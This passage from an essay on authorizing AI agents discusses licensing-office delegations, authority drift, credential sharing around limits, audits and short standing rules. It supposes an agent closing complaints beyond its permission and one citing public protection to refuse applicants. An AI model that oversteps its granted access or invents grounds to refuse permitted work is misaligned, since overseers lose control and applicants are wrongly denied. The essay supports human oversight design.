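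That is a good objection to a document that lists steps, but Delegation No. 12 lists permitted results. The agent can reach a renewal by any steps its other permissions allow, but it can only change "pending" to "renewed", and only if four facts hold. There are far fewer ways to change a licence than to prepare the change.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that, besides setting boundaries, people write down the considerations an agent should weigh when local rules don't cover a situation, and the conditions under which it must hand control back. In the licensing office, these considerations should affect only the choice between renewing and referring. If the agent could use "protect the public" as a reason to refuse someone, it would regain the discretion that clause 8 took away.

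The objection applies more strongly to a general office assistant, whose owner may not know what it will do next week. The owner can still let it read and draft freely. But if nobody can say in advance which statuses it may change, it is hard to see how anyone could have authorized those changes.

### Staff will work around strict limits

In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp draws on years of consulting to argue that hard limits on delegation can make systems less secure. Suppose you may read and update a database but may not delegate that access. You want to run a search with a program you don't fully trust. Since you can't give it read-only access, you hand over your own credential, and the program can then make updates in your name. Karp would replace the prohibition with a request not to delegate, or to delegate only under a stated policy. People could override the policy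 by giving a reason, and the log of exceptions would show where it needs to change.

His argument is convincing for access to documents, so clause 10 lets the agent pass on read access. It is less convincing for the power to renew, where a hard limit is right. If section 14A allows only a program that the registrar has approved, a clerk who types "urgent, queue too long" documents a breach but does not authorize another program.

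The office still has to remove the motive for getting around the authorization. Someone will probably lend the agent a password if referrals take six weeks, but nobody needs to if an officer can renew an urgent case by hand in two minutes. A backlog of overdue referrals is therefore an early sign that people may be about to share credentials.

### Practice drifts away from documents

Six months after the registrar signs an authorization, it may no longer describe the agent accurately. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls this "authority drift" and says that agents gain access through the systems they connect to, tools that developers add, and broad settings that nobody revisits. Kovalsky has a commercial interest because he works for Netskope, a security company, but his explanation is plausible. His main example is the theft in August 2025 of tokens belonging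 to a sales chat agent, which exposed data from more than 700 organisations. The theft illustrates the harm that excessive access can do, but it doesn't show that the agent's access had grown since anyone approved it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on an older finding from the study of institutions that organisations may adopt procedures to look legitimate without changing what they do. A signed authorization could easily become such a procedure. It might even make things worse, since an auditor who finds an impressive document may not check the account's permissions. *The Authority Resolution Framework* proposes measuring the gap between documented and actual authority.

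Once a month, the office can compare what the authorization document allows, what the agent's account can do, and what the log shows the agent has done. Suppose the document allows only renewals, but an administrator has also given the account permission to close complaints, and the log shows that the agent has closed 14. The deputy registrar should remove the permission and have an officer reopen those complaints, rather than amend the document to allow closing them, because the registrar never agreed to let software judge complaints.

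The office can also have the agent's account request a refusal on a dummy application each month. If the register accepts the request, the limit is not being enforced. The end date also helps if the registrar reviews these results before renewing the authorization for another year.

### Small organisations cannot afford it

A two-person association that certifies chimney sweeps has no deputy registrar, lawyer or authorization server. Writing a page like Delegation No. 12 might take a day, but the confirmation from insurers, the separate log and the daily sampling would take much more work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, written for Australian government bodies, recommends controls in proportion to how much an organisation uses agents. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify which controls the association should drop.

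*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* suggests that if the people who approve an action cannot get adequate access to the reasons and uncertainties behind it, reducing the action's scope or making it easier to reverse may be more defensible than producing more documents. The association could let the agent collect applications and prepare certificates while the secretary makes every entry. At five minutes for each of the 80 sweeps, the entries would take less than seven hours a year. The association would then need only a short note forbidding the agent to change statuses and an agent account without permission to change them.

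A small organisation has a weaker excuse if its agent decides thousands of cases a year, because a wrongful refusal harms people just as much when the certifying body has only two employees.

### When a short standing rule is enough

Many changes of status don't need fourteen clauses. A gardening club could adopt this rule:

> The membership secretary authorizes the renewals program to extend a membership by one year when the bank reports payment of the full fee. The secretary may stop the program or correct any entry. This authorization ends on 31 December 2027.

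The rule works because it requires no judgment from the program, the bank supplies the only fact that matters, and the club can easily undo a mistake. A member whose renewal goes wrong will also notice and report it. If any of these conditions fails, the rule needs more detail. For example, if the club may exclude members for bad conduct, the rule should refer the renewal of anyone facing a complaint to the committee.

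A short rule can also rely on other documents for what it leaves out, as the Australian biosecurity determination does. The Australian Government's *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Act 2021* requires the director to take reasonable steps to ensure that the program's decisions are consistent with the objects of the Biosecurity Act, and refers to general legislation for changing or revoking a determination. The government's online register lists 1 April 2034 as the determination's automatic repeal date. A newer instrument, the *Biosecurity (Electronic Decisions–Goods) Determination 2026*, went before both houses of Parliament in March 2026 and ends automatically in 2036. A company that copied the earlier determination's three pages without a comparable body of law behind them would have no rule on who must supervise the program, how to revoke the authorization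 or when it ends.

The club's rule assumes ordinary software that does one thing. If the club gave the same three sentences to an AI agent with full access to its membership list, the agent could also expel people, so the club would need to restrict the agent's account to renewing memberships. It might not need an agent at all. The cyber agencies recommend considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, and a few lines of ordinary code can renew a membership when a payment arrives.
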